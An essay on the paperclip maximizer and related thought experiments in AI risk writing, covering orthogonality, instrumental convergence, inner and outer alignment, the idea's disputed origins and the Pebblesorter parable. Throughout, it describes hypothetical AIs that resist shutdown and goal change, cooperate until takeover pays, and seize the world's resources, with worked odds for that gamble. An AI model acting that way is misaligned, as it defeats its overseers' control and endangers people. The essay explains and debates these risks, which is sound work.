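# Paperclips and Alien Goals as a Narrative Device in AI Risk Fiction

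## Why a fictional AI might want something trivial

A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, mentioned the idea on a mailing list in 2003. It has become the standard example of a machine that wipes out humanity without malice. Versions of it appear in short stories, novels, a browser game and detailed scenarios of how AI companies might lose control of what they build. Much of this fiction comes from the rationalist community, the writers and readers around the forum LessWrong and related blogs.

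Films more often give the dangerous machine a motive that viewers share. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills members of the crew after they decide to disconnect it. When the surviving astronaut removes its memory modules, HAL pleads with him and says, "I'm afraid, Dave." In *The Terminator*, Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a war to avoid being shut down. An essay on the website Human Progress describes both machines as having a humanlike drive to survive. Survival for its own sake, freedom, revenge and domination are *human-like ambitions*, which authors don't need to explain. A wish for paperclips is an *alien goal*, one that people find worthless, arbitrary or hard to understand. An author who picks such a goal has to show how a machine clever enough to be dangerous could want it, and risks readers missing the explanation and just finding the goal silly.

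### Goals, means and mistakes

The explanation starts with the difference between terminal and instrumental goals. A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, as a grandmother wants her grandchildren to be happy. An *instrumental goal*, such as money, computing power or staying switched on, is something an agent wants only because it helps with a terminal goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about.

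Most of the fiction relies on two claims about these goals, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave both their usual form. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal, so a machine far more intelligent than any human might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allows for a few exceptions. A very stupid system may be unable to have complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

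Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He leaves out wisdom and any capacity to see what is worth doing. Even if a fully rational being would grasp objective moral facts and act on them, his thesis could still hold, because a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty perceives those facts. Some stories are inspired by the objection that a really clever machine would recognize that its goal was stupid and drop it. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely any goal is in real machines.

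*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals will tend to seek the same means, especially resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot with no wish to live still has a reason to stay switched on until it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom's list of such means also includes greater intelligence, better technology and protecting the terminal goal from change, because an agent that stops wanting paperclips tomorrow will make fewer of them. He thinks that protecting the goal may matter more to software than survival does, since a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular body. HAL's fear as its modules are removed is therefore a very human trait, because a machine of the kind Bostrom describes would have no reason to mind losing them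 if another copy had the same goals.

*Goal specification* is the task of stating or training a goal so that a machine pursues what its makers meant. The makers can fail at this in two ways. In an *outer alignment failure*, they give the machine the wrong objective and it pursues that objective. The usual parallel is King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, groups him with the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the literal-minded genie. In an *inner alignment failure*, the makers train the machine on one objective and it learns to pursue another. For example, a robot trained to keep a kitchen clean might learn to care only about shine, and keep polishing a spotless counter forever. LessWrong writers later coined the name *squiggle maximizer* for an AI that wants tiny, meaningless molecular shapes that nobody asked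 for.

This vocabulary is hard for outsiders. Yudkowsky included both theses in a list for the economist Bryan Caplan and asked which items he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first item too full of jargon to say whether he agreed. One use of paperclips is to make the same points to readers who would be put off by terms like "orthogonality".

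### From paperclips to stamps

A small invented example shows how the theory turns into a plot. Suppose that an AI runs a factory and cares about one thing, the number of paperclips that will ever exist. If it goes on working under its owners' direction, it will make a million paperclips for certain. It could also try to take control of the world's industry. The attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Success means a trillion paperclips, and failure means that the owners shut the AI down before it has made any. On average the attempt yields

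0.001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000,000 paperclips,

which is a thousand times the certain million. So the AI gambles, although it will lose 999 times out of 1,000. A person in its place would hesitate, because a person has a life, friends and a reputation to lose, and because the second million of anything is worth less to people than the first. This agent has nothing on the other side of the scale.

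If the machine in the example made stamps instead of paperclips, the numbers and the plan would stay the same. It would need the same factories and electricity, and it would have the same reason to make sure nobody could switch it off. An observer could not tell the two machines apart until after the takeover, when one began making paperclips and the other stamps. Much the same is true of a machine that wants digits of pi, so an author can change the goal almost at will and keep the takeover. The machine still seeks power, but only as a means to its goal, and it would give up that power at once if doing so served the goal better.

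In the example, the gamble is worth taking as soon as its chance of success rises above one in a million. At that point the AI goes from working obediently to being an enemy, even though its goal has not changed. Bostrom warns that a machine may behave this way, cooperating with people for as long as that serves its goal and turning on them as soon as it expects to do better without them.

The AI would stay in its factory if it scored its output by the number of zeros in the paperclip count instead of the count itself. The certain million would then score 6, while the gamble would be worth 0.1% of 12, or 0.012. A goal with an upper limit could still lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom notes in a footnote that an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could make them, then use spare resources to check the count repeatedly and acquire more resources for further checks. Each check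 adds almost nothing, but the agent will never stop if checking has no downside and it has no better use for its time.

Critics of the argument mostly dispute its assumptions about the agent, not its arithmetic. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that a person sent for coffee doesn't start gathering all the resources in the world to be sure of getting it. She thinks the idea of a single-minded machine rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. She likes the science fiction author Ted Chiang's suggestion that the model for such a machine is the large corporation, which does pursue one goal regardless of the consequences. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, disagrees in the same article, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent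 agent able to form subgoals will work out that it has to survive.

The Human Progress essay raises a different objection. It accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence is independent of goals, but disputes that self-preservation follows from it. A chess program "wants" to win, but no chess program resists being switched off one move before mate, because its goal doesn't extend beyond the game. Designers could make the goals of other systems conditional in the same way, so that they apply only while the system is running and are always subject to new instructions.

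These are serious objections to a forecast that someone will build, or accidentally train, a machine with one lasting and unlimited goal. They matter much less to a story, because an author can assume such a machine exists and explore what follows. But a reader can then finish the story knowing exactly what a paperclip maximizer would do, with no idea how likely one is.

### Why paperclips and not conquest

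Even if the plot would be the same whatever the AI's goal, giving it a trivial one makes audiences less likely to see it as malicious. AISafety.info points out that when an AI in a film tries to take over the world, the takeover is usually a means to something else, and that Skynet's war can be read as a step it takes because humans threaten its goals. On that reading, Skynet and the paperclip maximizer act for the same reason. Yet the site also reports that many people in the field dislike the comparison, because popular culture treats Skynet as malicious when it ought to be merely amoral.

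A trivial goal most obviously removes malice as a motive. The goal doesn't involve people, so the machine has no reason to hate them. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, describes this as indifference rather than malevolence and compares it to human conduct. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because they bear the pigs a grudge. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. Motorway builders don't hesitate over an anthill. Yudkowsky put it more bluntly in the list he gave Caplan: the paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms it can use.

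Readers have no emotional stake in paperclips, so they can focus on the AI's reasoning. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* says the paperclip works as an example because it has "little apparent danger or emotional load", unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The page also considers an AI that eliminates cancer by instantly vaporising all human beings. The logic is the same, but readers who have lost relatives to cancer or have opinions about medical research may start to argue about whether the aim was a good one badly carried out.

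Sympathy for the machine is a related problem. Human Progress finds HAL's disconnection scene "unexpectedly poignant" and calls the astronaut an assassin, even though HAL has just killed his crewmates. A machine that begs for its life reminds audiences of prisoners and runaway slaves in literature, so they take its side, and the lesson becomes that people should have treated the machine better. The paperclip maximizer, by contrast, has no grievance, and kindness would not change its plans, so a reader looking for the injustice behind the revolt doesn't find one.

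Evolution gave people their values under particular pressures, and a mind with another origin need not share any of them. People tend to assume that a higher intelligence would be curious, appreciate beauty and care about others, because they associate these traits with wisdom in humans. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but have nearly identical brains and are close together in the space of all possible minds. A machine that solves every engineering problem on the way to a universe of paperclips, and sees nothing missing from it, shows how different a mind's values could be. A vengeful machine can't show this as clearly, because revenge is also a human value.

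Bostrom also argues that it is easier to build an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with human-like values, which would make the trivial goal realistic as well as convenient. He was writing in 2012 and had in mind programmers who would have to write the values down. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. According to AISafety.info, some people think misalignment of the King Midas kind has become less likely because these models appear to understand what people mean, though this is actively debated. An AI could still understand what people want without sharing their goals, which is the problem the paperclip argument describes.

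The goal's pettiness and lack of appeal make it useful as a device, but they can also lead readers to laugh at it and dismiss it. Even according to the Alignment Forum page, a universe of paperclips can look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence.

### The craft argument, and what readers said to it

Before the paperclip example existed, science fiction fans already used the phrase "humans in funny suits" for aliens that think just like people. *Humans in Funny Suits* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a strange appearance doesn't make a mind alien. Even a creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if she thinks like an English speaker from around the year 2000. By that standard, the Americans in the 1960 film *Psycho* struck Yudkowsky as more alien than most of the aliens on television.

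Yudkowsky argues that people predict one another by putting themselves in the other's place, because a human brain is too complicated for another brain to model piece by piece. They use their own brain to simulate the other person's anger or belief and see what it makes them want to do. He calls this *empathic inference*. It works because human brains are so alike, and it fails without warning on a mind built differently. Painters who showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses found the women attractive, and mistook their own reaction for a fact about the women that any monster would notice. An author whose computer rebels against its servitude may be making the same mistake by assuming that any mind would resent servitude as a human would.

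Yudkowsky doesn't think writers can stop imagining aliens as human just by trying harder. He says he can write a story about aliens with different emotions, but neither he nor his readers will be able to feel them. To illustrate, he invents a verb for an experience humans lack and tells the reader "you've never antled." He also objects to aliens who are simply incomprehensible and do whatever the plot needs. His example of a real alien is natural selection, which builds intricate machines but has no feelings. He says biologists needed decades, along with mathematics and experiments, to learn not to imagine themselves in its place.

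The paperclip solves this problem rather neatly. Readers can't share the desire for paperclips, but once they know the goal, they can work out the AI's next step by asking what would produce more, as in the stamp example. The AI's mind is foreign to them but still makes sense. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from theory. He argues that we can predict that a superintelligence will seek resources and security while knowing almost nothing about its final goal, though we can't predict which clever method it will use. This is close to ideal for an author, because readers know where the story is heading but can still be surprised by how it gets there.

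The essay's first readers were less convinced by it as advice to writers. In the comments on *Humans in Funny Suits*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that authors might know they will never create a real alien, and might sensibly settle for telling a good story. He thought the best they can do is write "hypothetical humans" who differ from us in one or two respects, like the three-sexed aliens in Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves*. Another commenter had often heard writers and readers warn against truly alien characters, because the audience can't empathize with them and enjoys the book less. When LessWrong reposted the essay four years later, in MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] Humans in Funny Suits*, a reader called OrphanWilde went further. Yudkowsky had criticized the *Star Trek* episode in which aliens have independently written the preamble to the US Constitution as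 a low point. OrphanWilde answered that *Star Trek* tells stories about humanity, and that humans in funny suits mean more to humans.

*The Aliens Are Us* (2016), an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, supports this. It discusses fiction about species with whom communication may be impossible in principle, such as the Ariekei, who can understand only single organisms that speak their own language. The article concludes that the reference point is still human even in this fiction.

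The reply seems right about *Star Trek*. It doesn't matter whether a real alien would write that preamble, so the episode can't mislead anyone about aliens. Fiction about AI risk is different because its writers often mean to show something that could happen, and in that case a humanlike motive in the machine would be a mistake about the world. But the reply still works as a warning about readers. *Not Built to Think About AI*, an introduction to AI risk, concedes that a realistic situation can be quite different from one that makes a good story, and a machine that wants only paperclips gives an audience very little to care about.

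A commenter on *Humans in Funny Suits* wrote that aliens who make no sense are all basically the same alien, while aliens who follow a logic foreign to human feeling are puzzles a reader can solve. The paperclip maximizer is probably the easiest such puzzle. A reader can solve it by the end of the first page, so the writer needs something else to sustain the rest of the story.

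## The paperclip maximizer in 2003 and the dispute over what it meant

The earliest known mention of the paperclip maximizer is in an email Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would take humanity beyond its biological limits. He wrote that hostile AIs disturbed him partly because he thought they would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that the goal seems extremely "stupid" to us, but that this reaction "relies on our full moral architectures". He didn't explain how a machine would come to have such a goal. Elsewhere in the thread he gave AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for an agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an example of a system that would be superhumanly effective, "unalterably hostile" and not sentient.

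In a podcast interview with the author Sam Harris, Yudkowsky later described the kind of argument he had been answering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He recalls someone asking who we are to constrain things smarter than ourselves, since whatever they create will be very worthwhile. He sympathized a good deal with the feeling but thought the argument was wrong about what a powerful AI would do. Paperclips stood for an outcome that even the most open-minded person would find worthless.

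He also explained to Harris why the machine would never conclude that its goal was stupid. It only has to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and which plan would produce a very large number. Both are questions of fact. A system that keeps answering them and acting on the answers is a paperclip maximizer, and it never has to evaluate whether paperclips are worth making.

Bostrom used the same example that summer at a conference in Baden-Baden, held from 28 July to 2 August. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) mentions paperclips twice. The first mention illustrates that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Such a mind might serve humanity with no desire to "liberate" itself, or its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The second mention, near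 the end, illustrates how good intentions could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the AI turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

People misunderstood the example early on. In February 2004 Yudkowsky was discussing it on SL4, another mailing list, which he had founded. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) quotes a reply from Keith Henson, who thought the AI might start thinking about what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, which do a better job, and end up making magnetic media. A sensible office supplier would reason like this, because paperclips are only a means of keeping papers together. A paperclip maximizer has paperclips as its terminal goal, so it has no reason to care about the papers.

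By 2018 Yudkowsky had a more careful answer for people who doubted that a clever mind could want paperclips. He asks them to imagine a visitor from another dimension who offers our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would make a lot of them, and we would also grow food and do research so that we could keep making them. The paperclip maximizer does the same planning without being paid. He told Harris that listeners tend to react in one of two ways. Some respect intelligence and can't see why something so smart would just make paperclips. Others think of AI as lifeless and obedient, so they easily accept that a machine might make paperclips forever but can't believe it would become powerful. An author who wants to convince both groups has to make the machine seem both brilliant and dangerous.

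### Who thought of it first

Yudkowsky's email is nearly five months older than Bostrom's talk, but that doesn't prove he had the idea first. Conference papers are due months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his in early 2003 or even late 2002. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites two of Yudkowsky's texts on other subjects but credits nobody for the paperclips. When Harris asked where the thought experiment came from, Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," but added that it could still be Bostrom, since he was relying on someone else's search of the mailing list archives.

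Yudkowsky believes that he wrote an even earlier message. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the email in which he first described losing control of an AI's goals, which then turn out to be best satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody seems to have claimed the money. A later AI-assisted search of the Extropians and SL4 archives found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. But the search clearly missed some messages, since it dated the first discussion of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, four months after the exchange with Henson.

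The two men later drew different lessons from the example. This could mean that each invented it independently, or that one borrowed it from the other to make his own point. The missing email might settle who was first. It would also show what Yudkowsky originally meant, which people have argued about much more.

### Two ways to end up with a paperclip maximizer

In Bostrom's version, the problem starts when the designers set the goal. In 2003 he assumed that they would specify a superintelligence's original motivations, and he recommended giving it a single, clearly identified top goal. Suppose a team wants an AI to run factories well, and tells it to make as many paperclips as possible because paperclips are easy to count. The team expects it to stop when the warehouse is full, but nobody includes that in the goal. As the AI becomes more capable, it may understand what the team expected,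 but its goal gives it no reason to comply.

The team can't rely on the AI to correct the mistake either, because it will protect its goal from change. Bostrom compares the AI to a true friend, who wants to go on caring about you and would never try to become someone who wants to hurt you.

Defining the goal more exactly doesn't necessarily help. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry by Yudkowsky and others, defines the machine's score as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. By this measure, a thousand paperclips that last one year are worth the same as one that lasts a thousand years. The AI would therefore try to make paperclips that don't rust. They wouldn't need to hold any paper, because a paperclip buried in a landfill scores as much per second as one on a contract.

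This version is a story about a wish that goes wrong. It has a scene in which someone gives the order, and readers can spot the mistake before the characters do, see who is to blame, and think of wording that might have saved everyone. Bostrom himself draws the moral of such stories, that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence "because we might get it".

In the version Yudkowsky says he intended, nobody wishes for paperclips. He told Harris he was worried about an AI ending up with "a randomly rolled utility function" that happened to be best satisfied by a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. A utility function assigns a score to every possible outcome, and the AI tries to bring about the one with the highest score. The makers want the AI to do something else, but the process that builds it leaves it with this function.

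An invented example shows how this might happen. A team wants an AI that makes people happy. They let it try things, have people rate the results, and use software to adjust it towards whatever earned good ratings. In all their tests, the happy people are also smiling. An AI that cares about smiles therefore does just as well as one that cares about happiness, and the team can't tell from the ratings which of the two they have built. Suppose it is the one that cares about smiles. While it is weak, its best way of getting smiles is to cheer people up, so the team is pleased with it.

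Later the AI learns to build things molecule by molecule. What it learned to value was a certain shape, and a shape doesn't need a person behind it. Suppose that the smallest object with the right shape weighs a billionth of a gram. A person who weighs 70 kilograms provides one smile, while the same amount of matter could provide

70,000 g ÷ 0.000000001 g = 70,000,000,000,000 smiles.

The AI stops cheering people up and starts using them as raw material, although its goal hasn't changed since the tests. The smiles come from an older example of Yudkowsky's. The Alignment Forum page on squiggle maximizers quotes his 2008 warning about an AI "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". If the team had told the AI to maximize smiles, the galaxy would end up looking the same, but the failure would be one of outer alignment instead of inner alignment. A story that begins after the AI has its goal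 can't show this difference, because it leaves out what the makers asked for.

Unlike smiles, which have something to do with happiness, the goal Yudkowsky had in mind would have no recognizable connection to its makers' intentions. In December 2018 he tweeted that the original idea was about a utility function that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled", and whose "maximum utility per gram" happens to be tiny molecular structures. The shapes are tiny because an AI that counts shapes and doesn't care about their size gets the most out of its material by making them as small as possible. The word "seems" matters because an AI with a truly random goal would be unlikely to behave well in training unless it was already pretending.

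Training may not be the only source of trouble. Yudkowsky told Harris that it is technically difficult both to give an AI a particular goal and to get it to keep that goal. This appears to contradict the argument that an AI will protect its goal, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky both limit that argument. Bostrom applies it to a machine with a definite top goal, and says it need not apply to humans, whose drives compete and who may not have a top goal. Yudkowsky says that humans may report different values as they get smarter, while a paperclip maximizer would not. An AI that starts out with competing drives might therefore revise them as it redesigns itself, and protect its goal only once it has settled on a definite one, such as making paperclips.

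This makes a much stranger story that is also harder to write. The makers can ask for something sensible and test the AI carefully, and it can appear to work for years. When it starts making its tiny shapes, the characters may not be able to explain why it chose them. Better wording would not have prevented this, because the order never became the AI's goal. The mistake happens in training, during millions of small adjustments to software that are hard to turn into a scene, but if a writer leaves the training out, the ending seems to come from nowhere.

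### What Yudkowsky says he meant

In the 2018 interview, Yudkowsky said that the example "got a little bit distorted" as people passed it on, becoming a story in which somebody builds a paperclip factory and the AI in charge takes over the universe. He returned to the subject on Twitter on 27 October 2022, and in the conversation that followed he called the usual reading "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and the lesson drawn from it "false and not valuable".

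His early messages do little to confirm that he meant the other lesson from the start. In March 2003 he wrote of "manufacturing" paperclips and mentioned neither molecules nor how the machine got its goal. In February 2004 he wrote of an AI transforming everything in sight into paperclips, again without explaining why it had that goal. His 2008 example of tiny smiling faces shows that he was thinking about microscopic shapes by then, but not what he had in mind in 2003. As late as 2016, in the list for Caplan that Econlib (2016) published, he used an ordinary paperclip maximizer to explain instrumental convergence and did not mention training, so a reader could not have learned from the list that the goal was supposed to be an accident.

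His memory may still be accurate, and he remembers the lost email as more detailed than the one from March. Without that email, the evidence for the original lesson is his own account, given many years later.

His claim about the factory is better supported. Neither he nor Bostrom wrote in 2003 that somebody ordered an AI to make paperclips. Bostrom's programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and Bostrom doesn't say what they were trying to achieve. His warning about wishes does suggest an order that the machine takes too literally, and because his example ends with factories, it is easy to imagine that it also starts in one. But later storytellers seem to have added the foolish owner who asks for paperclips.

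Many well-read people learned that version. On 7 January 2023, a LessWrong user posted the 2022 tweets and asked what was wrong with the paperclip scenario. The user had followed the usual introductions to AI risk, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Robert Miles's videos about a stamp collector and the explainer on the blog Wait But Why. After reading that the lesson was false, the user wrote, "I start to question my own sanity." Careless reading seems an unlikely cause, since the user had studied the most popular explanations and still learned the lesson that Yudkowsky rejects.

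### "Nobody would build that"

People who hear about the paperclip factory often object that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligence would tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky agrees. He told Harris that Google's researchers are "not dumb enough" to give an AI that order. He said the first general AI will come from a research lab that is trying to build one, and will not wake up by accident in a factory. He thinks such plots come from Hollywood, where scriptwriters need somebody to be stupid to create a conflict. The Alignment Forum page lists the fact that nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer among the reasons for choosing paperclips.

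A commenter in the 2023 thread defended part of the familiar version. The commenter agreed that the example isn't very useful if the danger comes from humans choosing a dumb goal and the AI doing exactly what they said, but argued that it can also show why you have to be "insanely precise" with an AI that will do exactly what you say. Otherwise it will "Goodhart" the goal. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it. For example, a school judged only on exam results may drop everything that isn't on the exam. A powerful AI given a sensible request could similarly maximize whatever its makers specified and sacrifice whatever they forgot to mention. The commenter thought this was probably why people used the paperclip example so often.

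This version answers the objection because it doesn't require anyone to be especially stupid. But unlike Yudkowsky's version, it still depends on an AI that follows its instructions to the letter, which is harder to believe of today's language models.

The same commenter explained that Yudkowsky expects developers to have only very imprecise ways of giving an AI a goal during training, much as evolution had only imprecise ways of shaping what humans want. Evolution favored ancestors who left more descendants, but many people enjoy sex and use contraception. Anyone who accepts this comparison can believe that a company might end up with a paperclip maximizer even if nobody there wanted paperclips. A skeptic could accept that training is imprecise and still doubt that it would go so badly wrong. Most humans still care about their children, even though they may not try to have as many as possible.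 The paperclip example can't settle this question, because it begins with a machine that already has its strange goal.

### From paperclips to squiggles

By April 2023, editors of the shared LessWrong and Alignment Forum entry had renamed the paperclip maximizer the "squiggle maximizer". They added a historical note explaining that many people had taken it to mean an AI told to make paperclips. The LessWrong edit history shows that the editors were unsure of the idea's history. They first credited it to Bostrom, then to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and finally to Yudkowsky's post on the Extropians list. The note at first stated as fact that the original lesson was inner alignment failure, but an editor later attributed this claim to Yudkowsky by adding "Yudkowsky has since stated".

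Little of the entry's text changed with its name. It still describes a machine that makes itself more intelligent to get more paperclips, and it still quotes Bostrom's line about turning space into paperclip factories. The separate entry *Paperclip maximizer* also remains, and its editors last updated it in October 2025. It uses the old example to explain why an AI would protect its goal and seek resources, an explanation that applies equally well however the AI acquired that goal.

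Some LessWrong readers disliked the new name, "squiggle maximizer". One argued that the paperclip maximizer, as people now understand it, is a different idea, and that it is "just etymology" that the two were once the same. Another called the paperclip maximizer a good story for newcomers that nobody expects to come true exactly. This reader thought "squiggle maximizer" sounded more like a theory about what an AI would really do after killing everyone, and asked where anyone had argued that it would make molecular squiggles rather than paperclips or anything else.

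The argument about utility per gram explains why an AI would make its favorite thing very small, but only if it wants as many copies of one thing as possible. Training might instead leave an AI with a mix of half-learned preferences, some of which have limits. A reader asked whether every AI with an inner alignment failure is supposed to be a squiggle maximizer, or whether this is only one kind. The smiling faces suggest that it is only one kind, since they are neither meaningless nor completely unrelated to what the makers wanted.

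The new name fixes the misunderstanding that bothered Yudkowsky. Nobody would ask an AI to make squiggles, so readers have to wonder how it came to have that goal. But squiggles are harder to picture than paperclips, and readers don't sense how absurd a trillion of them would be. The word is also less funny, which may matter for an idea that spread mostly because people repeated it.

Squiggles are also a weaker reply to the person Yudkowsky says he was originally arguing with, who believed that a superior mind would create something worthwhile even if we couldn't understand it. That person could easily say that a galaxy full of unfamiliar molecular shapes might be worth more than we know. It is much harder to say this about paperclips, because everyone knows what they are for, and Yudkowsky told Harris that however long you stare at one, "it still seems pretty pointless". An author who wants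 to tell Yudkowsky's version of the story could keep the paperclips and add an earlier scene in which the makers ask for something sensible and believe they have got it.

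## Pebble-sorters and baby-eating aliens

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is Yudkowsky's parable for people who think a superintelligence would notice that wanting paperclips is stupid. In it, a whole civilization has the stupid goal, and the reader is the clever outsider who can't see the point of it. A few months later he published *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella about two alien species whose values are far from trivial, one that eats its children and one that wants everybody to be happy.

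### A heap of 91 pebbles

The Pebblesorters live to make correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. They eat, mate and work only to sort more pebbles. They can't explain what makes a heap correct, and nobody remembers how they came to care. Yudkowsky suggests that the habit might have started with runaway sexual selection, the process that may have given peacocks their tails, or that more powerful minds might have made the species as a work of art and abandoned it.

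He doesn't tell readers the rule either, but they can work it out from the heap sizes. The Pebblesorters approve of heaps of 7, 13, 23, 29, 101 and 103, which are all prime numbers, meaning that nothing divides them evenly except 1 and the number itself. A heap is correct if the only way to lay it out in equal rows is as a single line. A heap of 23 is correct because two rows leave one pebble over, three rows leave two over, and four rows leave three over. Five or more rows would have at most four pebbles each, so they would only be the same rectangles turned on their side.

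Three thousand years ago the Great Leader Biko made a heap of 91 and declared it correct. It was an easy mistake to make, because 91 pebbles leave one over in two rows, in three and in five. But seven rows use up every pebble:

7 × 13 = 91

Biko's followers copied his heap for centuries. The best educated Pebblesorters gradually came to feel that the heap was wrong, and they scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's original, made of 91 different gemstones. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. Since 19 × 103 = 1957, this proved that 1957 is not prime, and both sides found it persuasive without being able to say why.

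LessWrong reposted the parable in 2012, and the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a society that doesn't know what its own values are. One reader hadn't noticed the primes until another commenter mentioned them. A reader who did see the pattern complained that creatures with computers would surely have found it too, and somebody replied that nobody reading a blog post would have noticed a harder one.

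### "It would see at a glance"

The Pebblesorters are about to build self-improving AI. The Heap Relativists, philosophers who think no heap is really correct or incorrect, warn that an AI might decide on heaps of 8. They want to strap bombs to all the computers so they can force it to make heaps of 7 instead.

Most Pebblesorters find this absurd. They think a brain the size of a planet would see at once that 8 is wrong. If Biko had built an AI whose only goal was to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, they are sure it would have become clever enough to notice the mistake and rewritten its goal to favor 101 or 103. They think any AI too stupid to do this would be too stupid to be dangerous. History seems to support them, since richer and better educated civilizations have come to agree about heaps their ancestors fought over. Their nearest animal relatives, the Pebpanzees, make only heaps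 of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect heap of 9, and fish make no heaps at all. So the Pebblesorters keep throwing algorithms together at random until some kind of intelligence comes out.

Readers can spot the mistake because they are in the AI's position. They know that 8 is 2 × 4, and with a calculator they could have prevented the war over 1957, but knowing the rule doesn't make them want to sort pebbles. One commenter argued that a superintelligence would easily work out the rule, so the parable showed that there was little to fear. Another replied, "You are smart enough to tell that 8 pebbles is incorrect," and asked whether the first commenter now planned to spend a lifetime building prime heaps. If not, the second commenter asked, how could the Pebblesorters be sure that they wouldn't get an AI just like the first?

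Biko's AI could learn that 91 is 7 × 13, and even that the Pebblesorters would one day be ashamed of such heaps. But like a paperclip maximizer, it would protect its goal, because switching to heaps of 101 would mean fewer heaps of 91.

The same reply works against the people who expect a superintelligence to give up on paperclips:

1. The Pebblesorters expect a superintelligence to make correct heaps because incorrect ones seem obviously stupid to them, and because the smarter creatures they know of make better heaps.
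2. They are right about both of these things, but a superintelligence might still not care about heaps. Humans are clever and don't.
3. People who expect a superintelligence to drop paperclips have similar reasons. Paperclips seem obviously stupid to them, and the wiser people they know of seem to have better values.
4. So these are not good reasons to expect a superintelligence to drop its goal.

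Smarter Pebblesorters make better heaps because they already want correct heaps, and intelligence helps them get what they want. They can't infer from this how a mind that wants something else would behave. Our own evidence has the same limit, since all the wise people we have met had human brains. Bostrom would later call the general claim, that intelligence and goals can vary independently, the orthogonality thesis. The parable supports only the weaker point that we have one less reason to be confident a smarter AI will have good goals. It leaves open whether any particular AI will have a bad one.

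The commenter who wasn't worried also argued that if the Pebblesorters program their AI to make "correct" heaps, it will work out what they mean better than they can. This is true if they manage to make it care about correct heaps. Someone replied that nobody doubts a superintelligence would know what we want, and that the problem is whether it would care.

In a sequel by another reader, a young researcher works out the rule behind the Pebblesorters' judgments and builds an AI that follows it exactly. At the end, the last surviving Heap Relativist watches the AI turn the Relativist's body into part of a heap of 300,007 pebbles. The AI has done nothing wrong by Pebblesorter standards, because Pebblesorters value heaps and not one another. Humans do value other humans, so an AI that shared their values would have a reason to keep them alive.

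### What a moral realist can reply

Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody believes. They might say that the parable is rigged, because pebble-sorting is so obviously arbitrary that clever outsiders ignore it. Cruelty could be different, since perhaps any sufficiently good reasoner would discover that it is wrong, just as mathematicians on any planet would discover the primes. One commenter, who believed that morality is "baked into the universe", called the parable a bit of a straw man because the Pebblesorters don't even try to give reasons for what they do. Another thought that some values might come with intelligence. If a mind has to get bored to be creative, then a superintelligence should care about variety and wouldn't be happy doing the same thing forever.

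Primes suit the parable well because any reasoner can discover them. Whether 91 is prime is an objective question, and both the AI and the Pebblesorters' enemies would answer it correctly, but the answer wouldn't make any of them want to build heaps. A moral realist who trusts a superintelligence to behave well therefore has to believe both that there are moral facts it would discover and that discovering them would change what it wants. The parable shows that the second belief doesn't follow from the first.

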